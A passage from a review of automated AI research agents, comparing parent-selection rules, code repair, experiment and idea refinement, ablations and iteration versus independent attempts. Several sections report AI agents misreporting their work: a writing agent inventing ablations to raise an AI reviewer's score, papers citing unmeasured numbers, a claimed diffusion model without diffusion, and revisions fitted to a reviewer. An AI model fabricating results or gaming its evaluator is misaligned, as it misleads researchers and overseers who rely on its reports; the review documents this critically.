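Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, use a simpler rule to choose parents in a successor to AIRA. They rank the N candidates from best to worst, so that the best has rank 1. The probability of choosing candidate i, whose rank is rᵢ, is

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T).

The denominator adds up the same expression for every candidate, so the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the rule favours higher-ranked candidates. With four candidates and T = 1, the numerators are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of rank. These add up to 10, so the best candidate has a 40% chance of being chosen. With T = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the numerators become 16, 9, 4 and 1.

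| Temperature | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| T = 2 | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% |

As T approaches zero, the rule always picks the best candidate. As T gets very large, every candidate becomes equally likely.

A value of T that makes selection fairly greedy in a small population makes it close to random in a large one. With 100 candidates and T = 1, the best candidate has only a 2% chance of being chosen, and lowering T to 0.5 raises this to 3%.

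Hambardzumyan and colleagues use ranks because the size of a meaningful difference varies so much between tasks. An improvement of 0.01 could be large for one measure and trivial for another. The drawback is that a candidate far ahead of the rest gets the same chance of being chosen as one barely in front.

Once the system has chosen a parent, a coding agent performs the mutation or crossover. The agent can run small experiments and fix bugs before submitting the new version. The system starts another trial as soon as a processor is free, without waiting for the rest of a generation to finish.

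### The same scores under different policies

Suppose the starting script, v0, has a loss of 3.30, and the next four trials produce v1 (3.26), v2 (crashes), v3 (3.28) and v4 (3.27). These scores are invented and the same for every agent, although in practice they would soon differ because the agents would extend different versions. The table shows which version each agent would extend after each result. It assumes that AIDE starts from v0 and writes no other drafts, that no agent manages to repair v2, and that the evolutionary agent keeps every working version and uses the rank rule with T = 1.

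| Latest result | Greedy | AIDE | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0: 3.30 | v0 | v0 | v0 |
| v1: 3.26 | v1 | v1 | v1 (67%) or v0 (33%) |
| v2: crash | v2 for a few repairs, then v1 | v2 (50%) or v1 (50%) | v1 (67%) or v0 (33%) |
| v3: 3.28 | v1 | v2 (50%) or v1 (50%) | v1 (50%), v3 (33%) or v0 (17%) |
| v4: 3.27 | v1 | v2 (50%) or v1 (50%) | v1 (40%), v4 (30%), v3 (20%) or v0 (10%) |

Monte Carlo tree search also takes into account which version each new version came from. Suppose v1 and v3 came from v0, and v2 and v4 came from v1. If the scores are rescaled so that 3.26 becomes 1 and 3.30 becomes 0, and the crash also counts as 0, the v1 branch has three visits and an average score of 0.58, while the v3 branch has one visit and a score of 0.5.

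With c = 1, the formula gives about 1.26 for the v1 branch and 1.68 for the v3 branch, so the agent extends v3. With c = 0.1, the values are 0.65 and 0.62, so it follows the v1 branch and extends v4, the better of v1's two descendants. It doesn't extend v1 itself in either case, although v1 has the best score.

The evolutionary agent has a 30% chance of building on v4 in the next trial, while the greedy agent and AIDE would not build on it. This helps if v4 is the deeper network and only needs a better learning rate. But the evolutionary agent also has a 60% chance of spending that trial on something other than v1, which is a disadvantage if v1 still has plenty of easy improvements left.

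## What gets refined, the code, the experiment or the idea, and which refinement contributes most?

An agent can use its results to repair its code, change its experiment or replace its idea. Among tests that isolate one of these steps, the evidence is strongest for code repair, because fewer experiments ran to completion when developers removed or weakened it. There is less evidence on changing experiments and ideas, mainly because developers have rarely removed those steps and measured the difference. Changing the experiment or idea may still matter more, since code repair mostly determines whether an agent gets a result, and an experiment that runs perfectly can still be worthless. The systems' own developers ran most of the tests, few of which cover more than 50 research problems.

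### Repairing the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that tests whether agents can fill gaps in real research code. It uses 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the code of four machine-learning papers. In the basic task, one function is missing. The agent reads a copy of the paper without its numerical results, writes the function and runs the paper's experiments. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

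Kim and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model on this task. In the fixed version, software retrieves relevant passages from the paper and the code, the model writes the function once, and the software runs it. In the interactive version, the model decides which files to read, what to edit and when to run the code, for up to 50 steps. If the code crashes, the model can read the error and try again, as AIRA2's coding agent does. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks in the fixed version and 35.3% in the interactive one. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 27.8% in the fixed version and 33.3% in the interactive one.

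In one interactive run, GPT-4o wrote a function that crashed because one of its inputs was on the graphics card and the other wasn't. The error message identified the problem, and the agent added a line to move the second input. First attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, 29.1% of runs recovered to working code, and 18.6% ended with code that was also correct. Today's models presumably crash less often, which would leave less to repair.

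This comparison doesn't isolate debugging, because the interactive agent also chooses what to read and can make many more model calls. A fairer control would let the fixed version write several functions and keep one that runs. The samples may also be smaller than they look, since the fixed scores match 3 passes out of 36 tasks for GPT-4o and 10 for o3-mini, and o3-mini's interactive score matches 12. If so, o3-mini gained only two tasks, though GPT-4o's gain is harder to dismiss.

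Extra reasoning only partly made up for a lack of feedback. In the fixed version, o3-mini's score rose from 8.3% with no reasoning to 27.8% with up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but doubling that limit lowered the score to 25.0%. Interactive agents' scores levelled off at around 38.9% as Kim and colleagues allowed more steps. Harder tasks remained difficult even with interaction, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 8.5% when two functions were missing.

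AutoExperiment supplies the idea and the experiment, so it can't show how much repair contributes over a whole project. A test in *AutoResearchClaw* comes closer. When an experiment crashes, this system diagnoses the error, writes a targeted fix and reruns the experiment. The developers ran the full system three times on each of ten machine-learning topics, then did the same without this "self-healing". The full system completed a paper on all ten topics, and the reduced version on six. The reduced version failed all three attempts on each of the other four topics, so a single unlucky crash can't explain those failures.

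But the ablation probably removes more than code repair. The developers describe self-healing as also including the decision to change the experiment or the hypothesis, and they don't test that decision separately from code repair. They attribute the missing papers to crashes, because without repair the first runtime error ends the run. This is plausible. In a separate set of 70 runs with the complete system, 13 failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write without a usable measurement.

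The developers also credit repair for their system's lead over AIDE, the tree-search agent, on 25 topics when both used the same language model. Their fully automatic version scored 0.56 out of 1 for running experiments, and AIDE scored 0.42. They say AIDE discards experiments that crash, but AIDE has an operator for debugging them, so something else may explain the gap.

The best-controlled test of code repair varies only the information the agent receives after a crash. *DOLPHIN* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets up to five attempts to debug the code for each idea. When the system received only the error trace, which lists the function calls that led to the crash, 14 of 42 ideas ran successfully.

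An error trace can point to the wrong part of a neural network, because a module may crash when the mistake is in the one that passed it data of the wrong shape. Much of the trace also concerns libraries that the agent didn't write. Dolphin picks out the parts of the trace that refer to code the agent wrote, and has the model describe how that code fits together before attempting a fix. With this method, 21 of the 42 ideas ran. When the model described the code without filtering the trace, the number stayed at 14. The agent had the same limit on attempts in each case, so the gain came from better feedback.

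In *AI-Researcher*, Tang, Xia and colleagues use a second agent to catch errors that don't cause a crash. A Code Agent writes a prototype and tests it on a small amount of data. An Advisor Agent then compares the code with each component of the original idea, examines the results, and recommends corrections or further experiments. Successful prototypes go on to a full experiment, while the system labels an idea unfeasible if its prototype keeps failing. The Advisor Agent's feedback mostly changes the code and the experiments, not the idea.

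Many errors remained. With Claude models, 93.8% of projects ended with code that ran, but the code's average correctness was only 2.65 on a five-point scale. In one project, a version based on GPT-4o models claimed to have built a diffusion transformer, a type of generative model, but its code contained no diffusion. The main ablation by Tang and colleagues changes only the language model, so it doesn't measure how many errors the Advisor Agent caught.

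### Changing the experiment

Once the code works, an agent can adjust the method and test it again. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts with a published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, and works on it in three stages:

1. Four attempts run in parallel until one of them produces a working implementation, with a limit of 12 rounds.
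2. In each of up to 50 further rounds, the agent takes either that first implementation or the best version so far, thinks of a change and tests it. The stage ends when a working version beats the published method.
3. The agent runs ablations on the winning version and tests how much its settings matter.

The second stage makes small gains hard to trust. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of beating the published method by luck. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The agent stops at the first win, and the ablations that follow explain the method without changing it. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be due to chance.

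Other gains were invalid. One of the published methods detects images that belong to none of a model's known categories. The agent tried to improve it by normalising results within each batch of images, but the test code put known and unknown images in separate batches. Each batch's statistics therefore depended on the answer the method was supposed to find. The agent often arrived at invalid solutions like this, and more rounds of refinement would only have given it more chances to do so.

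The system needed about ten ideas to get one success for each of its three starting papers, and people filtered out some of those ideas. Miyai and colleagues evaluated the finished papers, so their evaluation doesn't show what the second or third stage contributed.

Fifty rounds of changes can also leave a method cluttered. One of the system's papers describes a step that is optional in the code and that the experiment never used. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that addresses this problem by using ablation results to revise the method. The system plans and runs a set of ablations, and a critic agent looks for components that don't help. Another agent then removes or reworks those components. The system keeps the new version only if it performs better than the old one, and then repeats the ablations on it.

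In the running example, suppose an agent has lowered the loss by combining a deeper network with a new learning-rate schedule. If removing the schedule leaves the loss unchanged, the agent can continue with the simpler method. If removing it lowers the loss, the schedule was doing harm that the gain from the deeper network had hidden.

Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 problems from recent machine-learning papers. It beat the published method on 86 of them, with a median gain of 7.7%. But the main paper reports no test with the ablation loop switched off, so how much the loop contributed to that gain is unknown.

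They did test a later step in which an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer reads the draft, and the system runs new experiments to answer its objections and revises the paper. ScholarPeer's verdict should improve, since the system is trying to satisfy it. A second AI reviewer that played no part in the revisions provides more useful evidence.

| Papers accepted, out of 49 | ScholarPeer | Outside AI reviewer |
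|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23 | 24 |
| After one round | 39 | 36 |
| After two rounds | 46 | 34 |

The first round raised scores from both reviewers, but the second raised only ScholarPeer's. By then the system may have been fitting its papers to what ScholarPeer scores highly. The first-round gain is fairly large, but it combines the effects of new experiments and better writing. A control that revised the text without running new experiments would separate the two.

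Such a control matters because a writing agent can satisfy a reviewer by inventing experiments. When an AI reviewer told Jr. AI Scientist that its ablations were insufficient, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Explicit instructions and clearer summaries of the real results reduced the problem, but two of the three papers that Miyai and colleagues released still described side experiments that were never run. To guard against this, Nam and colleagues re-ran the code behind 49 papers and confirmed the reported scores in all of them.

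### Changing the idea

Dolphin also uses its results to choose new ideas. In each round, it generates 20 ideas, removes duplicates and ideas that don't seem novel, and tests the rest. It then classifies each result as an improvement, no change or a decline relative to the starting code. It adds successful ideas to the next round's prompt so that the model can build on them.

Dolphin stores a summary of each unsuccessful idea as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new idea's embedding has a similarity above 0.8 to any stored one, Dolphin discards the idea without testing it. This saves experiments, but in the running example Dolphin might permanently reject the deeper network after one failure with a poor learning rate.

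The share of tested ideas that improved on the starting code rose after the first round:

| Round | Ideas that ran | Ideas that improved performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that feedback improves the ideas, but the sample is too small to show it. Nine of the 21 ideas succeeded, or 43%. If feedback made no difference and every round had that success rate, we would expect 3.0, 2.6 and 3.4 successes in the three rounds. The actual number in each round was within one of the expected number. The test also lacked a no-lineage control, in which the agent has the same budget but can't see its earlier ideas and results.

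Dolphin's figures allow a rough comparison between repairing code and changing ideas. Better debugging allowed seven more ideas to run, which would mean three extra improvements at a success rate of 43%. The second and third rounds produced seven improvements from 14 ideas, compared with the four expected at the first round's success rate. Taken at face value, this means feedback on ideas also added three improvements, but only the debugging gain comes from a controlled comparison.

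ScientistTwo changes its ideas more freely. An agent reads the logs of successful and failed ideas and proposes new ideas based on them. Each round also includes some untested ideas from the original list, so that the search isn't limited to variations on early attempts. On 49 problems, performance improved most in the first few rounds. After the first round, the agent had developed most of the new best ideas from earlier results.

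This is encouraging, but trying more ideas could have raised the best score even without feedback. The original ideas were also at a disadvantage in later rounds because the system had already used the ones it rated most novel.

Nam and colleagues give one example of a further step, revising the idea after a review. The task was machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. ScientistTwo raised the overall score from the published method's 0.705 to 0.897. An AI reviewer then judged the method insufficient, and the system's revised idea scored 0.916. Most of the gain came before the revision, and one example isn't enough to tell how often such revisions work.

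AutoResearchClaw has an explicit rule for deciding when an idea should change. After the experiments, three agents debate the results. One looks for strong findings, another questions whether they are statistically significant, and the third checks for problems such as data leakage. The system then makes one of three decisions:

- **Proceed:** the evidence supports the hypothesis, so the system starts writing.
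- **Refine:** the results are weak but the direction seems sound, so it revises the experiment and runs it again.
- **Pivot:** the approach is fundamentally flawed, so it returns to forming hypotheses, with the failure as new evidence.

The default limits are ten refinements and two pivots. The rule is useful because it separates a badly tested idea from a bad one, which Dolphin's filter doesn't do. However, its value depends on how well the system can tell the two apart. The developers' ablations include no version that can repair its code but can't pivot, so it isn't clear how much pivoting helps.

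### Comparing the parts of one system

AutoResearchClaw's ablations are still the most useful for comparing contributions, because the developers removed several parts from the same system. They ran each version three times on the same ten topics and kept the best paper for each topic. An AI judge scored papers from 1 to 10, with 5 or higher counting as acceptance.

| Version | Topics completed | Average score of completed papers | Papers accepted |
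|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| No debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| No self-healing | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Neither debate nor self-healing | 4 | 3.47 | 0 |
| No check on reported numbers | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |

Self-healing had the largest effect on whether the system finished, and debate on the quality of the finished work. Removing self-healing probably did more harm than the score shows, because the score leaves out the four topics that failed, and the developers say the remaining topics were easier.

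The debate ablation removes both of the system's debates, one held before the experiments to criticise the hypotheses and one held afterwards to criticise the conclusions, so its result does not isolate the effect of refining ideas. Only the second debate uses experimental results, and its benefit may come from more careful claims in the paper as well as from better decisions about what to try next.

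Lessons from earlier runs had a smaller effect. After each run, the system records what went wrong and how to avoid it, and adds relevant lessons to later prompts. A lesson loses half its weight every 30 days. The developers found that keeping lessons indefinitely led to contradictory advice after about 15 runs, while a seven-day half-life discarded useful lessons too soon.

Running the system again may have contributed as much as any of these parts. In a separate experiment on the same ten topics, single runs of the fully automatic system averaged 4.03 on the eight topics that produced valid papers. The best of three runs averaged 5.62, a difference of 1.59, which is larger than the 1.37 points lost by removing debate. However, the two averages cover slightly different topics, and taking the highest of three scores can raise the average through luck in the judging.

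The last row of the table covers a version of the system without its check on reported numbers. The full system keeps a registry of every number its experiments produce and rejects a paper if a number in the abstract, experiments or results isn't in it. Removing this check raised the number of accepted papers from three to five, but the developers examined those five by hand and found that three contained values no experiment had measured. That left two accepted papers with sound numbers, one fewer than the full system produced.

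The AI judge had evidently accepted invented results, which is a reason to be cautious about the other scores too. AI judges also disagree widely. When Tang and colleagues compared AI-Researcher's papers with human papers on the same problems, GPT-4o rated 82% of AI-Researcher's papers as comparable in quality, while o3-mini rated only 14% as comparable. Nam and colleagues ran four public AutoResearchClaw papers through their two AI reviewers, and neither accepted any. Developers' comparisons also tend to place their own system first, as they did for AutoResearchClaw, Jr. AI Scientist and ScientistTwo.

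### Seven levels of human involvement

In the separate experiment with single runs, the developers tested how much human advice improves AutoResearchClaw's papers and when it helps most. They compared seven modes, which differ in how many of the system's 23 stages receive advice. They wrote the advice in advance, so no one responded live to the system's work.

| Mode | Stages with advice | Valid papers, out of 10 topics | Average score | Papers accepted |
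|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

*AutoResearchClaw* reports an 87.5% acceptance rate for CoPilot among valid papers. Across all ten topics, the rate is 70%, still the highest.

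Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each contain half of CoPilot's advice. The early advice covers the choice of literature, the hypotheses and the experimental design. On one topic, it cut an unrealistic plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. This made the work more manageable but hardly raised the average score. The late advice covers the analysis, the draft and the final quality check. It improved the papers that had enough evidence but couldn't supply missing measurements. CoPilot did much better than either half, so the two kinds of advice seem to work best together.

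Step-by-Step scored 2.16 points lower than CoPilot on the topics where both produced papers. This is odd, because Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's main stages, and the developers say that every mode received the same advice at the stages it covered. The developers think that approving every routine stage added noise, but it isn't obvious why approvals would do so much harm, and with only ten topics, some of the gap could be luck. The results are stronger evidence that well-placed advice helps than that extra supervision makes papers worse.

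A task comparing cross-validation strategies shows what the advice added. These strategies are ways of splitting a small dataset to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, the system tested eight strategies and got exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them. An automatic check warned that the conditions were identical, but the system still wrote the paper, which scored 4.0. The check on reported numbers didn't stop it either, because the experiment had actually produced the zeros.

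In CoPilot mode, the system was advised to make sure that the strategies gave different results and that the slowest one would fit the time limit. It then tested nine versions, found measurable differences between them, and wrote a paper that scored 8.0. The code had run in both cases and the research question was the same, so the advice improved the experiment, at a point where the automatic system had failed to act on a warning.

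## Why should iteration help discovery, and when should it not?

Few developers have tested whether changing the idea helps, so much of the case for iteration rests on general arguments. The four main ones are that testing an idea reveals what nobody could judge on paper, that improvements can build on one another, that failures provide information, and that adapting to results can take far fewer tests than following a fixed plan. Each argument depends on conditions that only some research problems meet.

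### Running an idea reveals what paper can't

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence that ideas are hard to judge in advance. The study started with ideas for new methods for prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had rated these ideas as written proposals in an earlier study.

Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing whether the idea came from a person or an AI. Nineteen came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

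| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, after running | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, after running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ones on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly more. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

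When reviewers had only read the proposals, they often assumed that a method would work. Once they had results, they could see whether it did, and they also noticed weak baselines, missing ablations and high computing costs. Part of the drop came from six AI ideas that had called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

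Ideas' scores on paper mostly correlated only weakly with their scores after the experiment. This is a problem for a pipeline like The AI Scientist, which rates its own ideas before testing any of them. The finding supports running experiments, which best-of-N also does, but it doesn't show that the results of one experiment should influence the next. The study also covers only prompting ideas and an old model, so the correlation may be different today.

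Judging ideas before testing them can also help. *Rehearse* (2026) describes an agent that compares several candidate changes before each run, using records of similar attempts and their outcomes. Over 4,000 training runs on three research loops, this produced better final results from the same number of runs. Late in the search, the agent made predictions about as often as before, but fewer were right.

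### Improvements can build on one another

Suppose the training script in the running example has five settings that could be improved, and each proposal for a setting has a 20% chance of improving it. A loop that works on one setting at a time and keeps its successes needs an average of 25 trials to improve all five. An independent attempt would have to improve all five at once, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125.

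This assumes that each change helps on its own and still helps when combined with the others, which wouldn't hold for a deeper network that also needs a new learning rate.

*OR-Agent* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that generating ideas is only the beginning of research, and that good results usually come from refinement and repeated diagnosis of failures. The system designs algorithms for problems such as vehicle routing, and investigates each starting point at length before moving on. It was compared with four evolutionary systems on 12 problems. Scores were rescaled so that the best system on each problem got 1 and the worst got 0. OR-Agent averaged 0.92, and the best of the other four averaged 0.58. But the systems differ in many ways, so refinement may not explain the gap.

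### Failures can show where to look

A failure is most useful if the agent can tell what went wrong. If a project has ten decisions with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works, independent guesses would take 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that learns only that a combination failed can avoid repeating it, which cuts the average to about 512. But if the agent learns which decision was the first wrong one, it can correct that decision and keep the earlier ones. It then needs six attempts on average and at most 11.

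Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a more general version of this for language models that retry reasoning problems. In their theory, the model reflects on each failed attempt and identifies a step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts. If the model finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options at each step. With independent attempts, it can grow exponentially.

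The advantage disappears if the model detects only late mistakes. When reflection covers just the second half of an n-step solution, the chance of getting the first step right can stay the same for as many as 2^(n/2) attempts. Trehan and Chopra's failed world-model project had a similar problem: the first mistake, which was in the plan, couldn't be identified from the zeros in the final plots.

*ReAPO* (2026) compares independent answers from a small model on competition mathematics with pairs of attempts, in which the second attempt can use a verifier's verdict on the first. Independent answers did slightly better at very small budgets, but at large budgets it took about 1.7 times as many of them to reach the same success rate as the paired attempts.

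In contrast, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent attempts beat successive ones for three models on the same competition. That paper selects a final answer by a vote among the independent attempts, whereas *ReAPO* counts a success if any attempt is right. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

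### Adapting can save tests

Suppose a training script used to work and one of the last 1,024 edits broke it. Testing the version halfway through shows which half contains the bad edit, and repeating this on the remaining edits finds it in ten tests. A plan fixed in advance needs 1,023 tests to be certain of finding it, one for each intermediate version.

A compromise is to test in rounds. The first round could test 31 evenly spaced versions, which narrows the search to a block of 32 edits, and a second round of 31 tests would find the bad one, for a total of 62 tests. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) shows that searching an ordered list of n items in k rounds takes on the order of k·n^(1/k) tests.

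This works because each test gives information about many edits at once. If one of 1,024 ideas works, and testing one reveals nothing about the others, the only way to save tests is to stop at the first success. Brânzei and colleagues show that this saves about half the tests on average and that no strategy can do much better.

Sometimes adapting saves nothing even though each test is informative. In group testing, one test can check several items at once for a fault. If exactly one of 1,024 items is faulty, repeated halving finds it in ten tests, but a fixed plan can also find it in ten. If the items are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in binary and each test covers all the items with a 1 in a particular digit, each result gives one digit of the faulty item's number.

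With more faults, adapting can help again. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) explains that finding K faults among N items with certainty takes on the order of K log N adaptive tests. A fixed plan needs at least on the order of K² log N / log K tests.

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions with uncertain outcomes, measure the benefit of adapting with the adaptivity gap. This is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive strategy's expected value to the best fixed plan's. According to *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced the measure for the problem of filling a knapsack with items of known value but uncertain size.

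In one version of the problem, overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that the adaptivity gap for this version is between 2 and 8.47. Checking just once how full the knapsack is can raise the expected value by a factor of up to 1.69.

The gap is smaller if the agent may test a limited number of ideas from a fixed list and keeps the best, and the results are independent. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) cites a theorem that, for problems with diminishing returns such as this one, a fixed plan can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best adaptive plan's value. Adapting can therefore improve on the best fixed plan by at most 58%. The gap can be much larger under more complicated rules about which ideas the agent may test and keep together. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) shows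 that it can grow roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of ideas.

These theorems assume that the agent knows each idea's chances in advance and that testing one idea gives no information about the others. In research, a result may change the odds for many other ideas or suggest one that wasn't on the list. Adapting could therefore help much more, as it does in the search for the bad edit.

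### One climber against a hundred independent draws

A simple model illustrates how the outcome depends on the supply of improvements. Its numbers don't come from any real agent.

Suppose the quality of independent attempts follows a normal distribution. The best of 100 attempts is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This expected maximum grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, so 1,000 attempts would raise it only to about 3.2 standard deviations.

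Suppose a hill-climber starts at the mean, and each trial has a 20% chance of improving its current version by 0.2. Failed trials leave that version unchanged. After 100 trials, it would have made 20 improvements on average and reached 4.0. Independent sampling would need nearly 20,000 attempts to match that.

But easy improvements tend to run out. Suppose the climber's success rate halves after every five successes. The first five take about 25 trials and the next five about 50. The last 25 trials, at a success rate of 5%, add only one or two more successes. The climber ends at about 2.25, which is worse than best-of-N.

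| Trials | Best of N independent attempts | Climber with a steady success rate | Climber whose success rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

The trial budget also matters, because even the steady climber is behind for more than 50 trials, and the slowing one catches up only after about 140. The steady climber's score of 8.0 is mostly a sign that its success rate couldn't stay constant for that long in practice.

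The model assumes that every trial uses the same amount of resources, that scores contain no noise, and that all improvements are the same size and add up. It also assumes that independent attempts differ from one another. If an agent keeps proposing the same few ideas, 100 attempts may be only as useful as a far smaller number of distinct ones.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that a loop commits too early to a poor direction. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) studied loops on five tasks, including packing circles into a square and planning a route through 100 cities. Across 75 versions of the search procedure, the median score of a run's first 15 attempts could predict the best score the run would reach.

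An agent can also stop too soon. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that tended to accept the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass and then write their report.

Defenders reply that the agent should explore before it refines. Sakarvadia and colleagues used part of the token budget on independent attempts until the results stopped improving, then started the loop from the best attempt. With the same total tokens, this did better on average than using only a loop or only independent attempts. When they gave three existing systems the best early attempt as a starting point, final scores rose by 2–21%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with early scores, because they changed the starting point deliberately.

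Another option is to restart the search or split it into separate branches, but this leaves fewer trials for each attempt. In the worked model, splitting 100 trials among four steady climbers would give a best result of about 1.4, compared with 4.0 for a single climber. Splitting makes sense only if some starting points are much more promising than others. Liu and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, very deep and very shallow searches both did worse than one of moderate depth.

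Another objection is that loops produce near-duplicates, meaning different edits that do much the same thing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran a loop modelled on autoresearch for 500 trials on each of four language-model tasks. The text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50–70%.

He and colleagues responded by favouring neglected kinds of change and rejecting proposals that were too similar to recently accepted ones. By trial 300, the number of kinds had fallen by 28% instead of 68%. Making the model's output more random had little effect.

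More variety doesn't necessarily improve the score the agent is optimising. With more variety, that score improved about as much as before, and the benefit appeared on other tests. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several ways of keeping attempts diverse and found no consistent improvement. The attempts in their best runs also became less varied over time, perhaps because the agents had found something worth refining.

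Independent attempts can also be near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues asked a model for separate ideas on a packing problem and got slight variations on one formula. Asking for several distinct ideas in a single call produced more variety but shorter descriptions.

Loops may also select attempts that scored well by luck, a problem they share with best-of-N. If luck varied as much as real quality in the worked model, the winner of 100 independent attempts would score 3.5, but its real quality would be about 1.8. In a loop, a lucky score also becomes the one to beat, so the agent may build on a useless change and then reject real improvements that score lower.

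The usual response is to evaluate more carefully, for instance by repeating promising runs or testing them on separate data. In work by He et al., the gains reported by the loop were at least twice as large as those on other tests. They added a check every ten trials, and the system went back to an earlier version if the agent's own score had improved much more than a separate score. Such checks use computing time that could have gone towards more trials.

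Finally, a strict loop cannot run trials in parallel. At five minutes each, 100 trials take more than eight hours in sequence but five minutes on 100 machines. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs one experiment at a time despite the delay, because this gives a clear result for each hypothesis.

Running trials in batches is a reasonable compromise. In the search for the bad edit, using two batches takes about six times as many tests as repeated halving but a fifth of the time.

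### When a loop should win

These arguments suggest four conditions that favour loops, and researchers can test each of them.

**A loop should do best where improvements stay frequent.** In the worked model, with gains of 0.2 and 100 trials, the climber beats best-of-N only if more than one trial in eight succeeds. Researchers can record how often a real agent's changes help and how quickly that rate falls.

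**Failures should be informative.** To test this, researchers can give one agent the full record of its failures and another only its current best version, with the same budget. If the two do equally well, the first agent is learning little from its failures.

**Each trial should use little of the budget.** If the budget allows only 20 trials, independent attempts may well do better than a loop, but a loop has more time to accumulate gains over several hundred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of autoresearch partly to its short time limit, which stops one failed experiment from using too much of the budget.

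**The score should be trustworthy.** The *Guide* also credits autoresearch's single score, which shows unambiguously whether the loss fell. But the loss can fall by luck, so researchers should re-score the winners from the loop and from best-of-N on fresh data. If the loop's lead disappears, the loop was probably fitting the score instead of improving the model.

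## With the same budget, do agents that learn from results beat independent attempts?

Often they do, but the advantage ranges from large to negligible, and most studies run too few searches to measure it well. Feedback clearly helped in two studies of language-model training. On mathematical and optimisation problems, the gap was much smaller, and independent attempts sometimes won.

### Ideas for training language models

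Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an executor, a system that takes research ideas in plain English and returns their measured performance. For each idea, a language model writes ten candidate edits to the starting code in parallel. If an edit doesn't fit the code, the model can revise it up to twice. The executor takes the first edit that fits and runs the experiment on a cluster of graphics processors. If the program crashes, the executor doesn't repair it and the idea gets no score. Results can therefore improve only later ideas, which makes the system a fairly clean test of whether feedback leads to better ideas.

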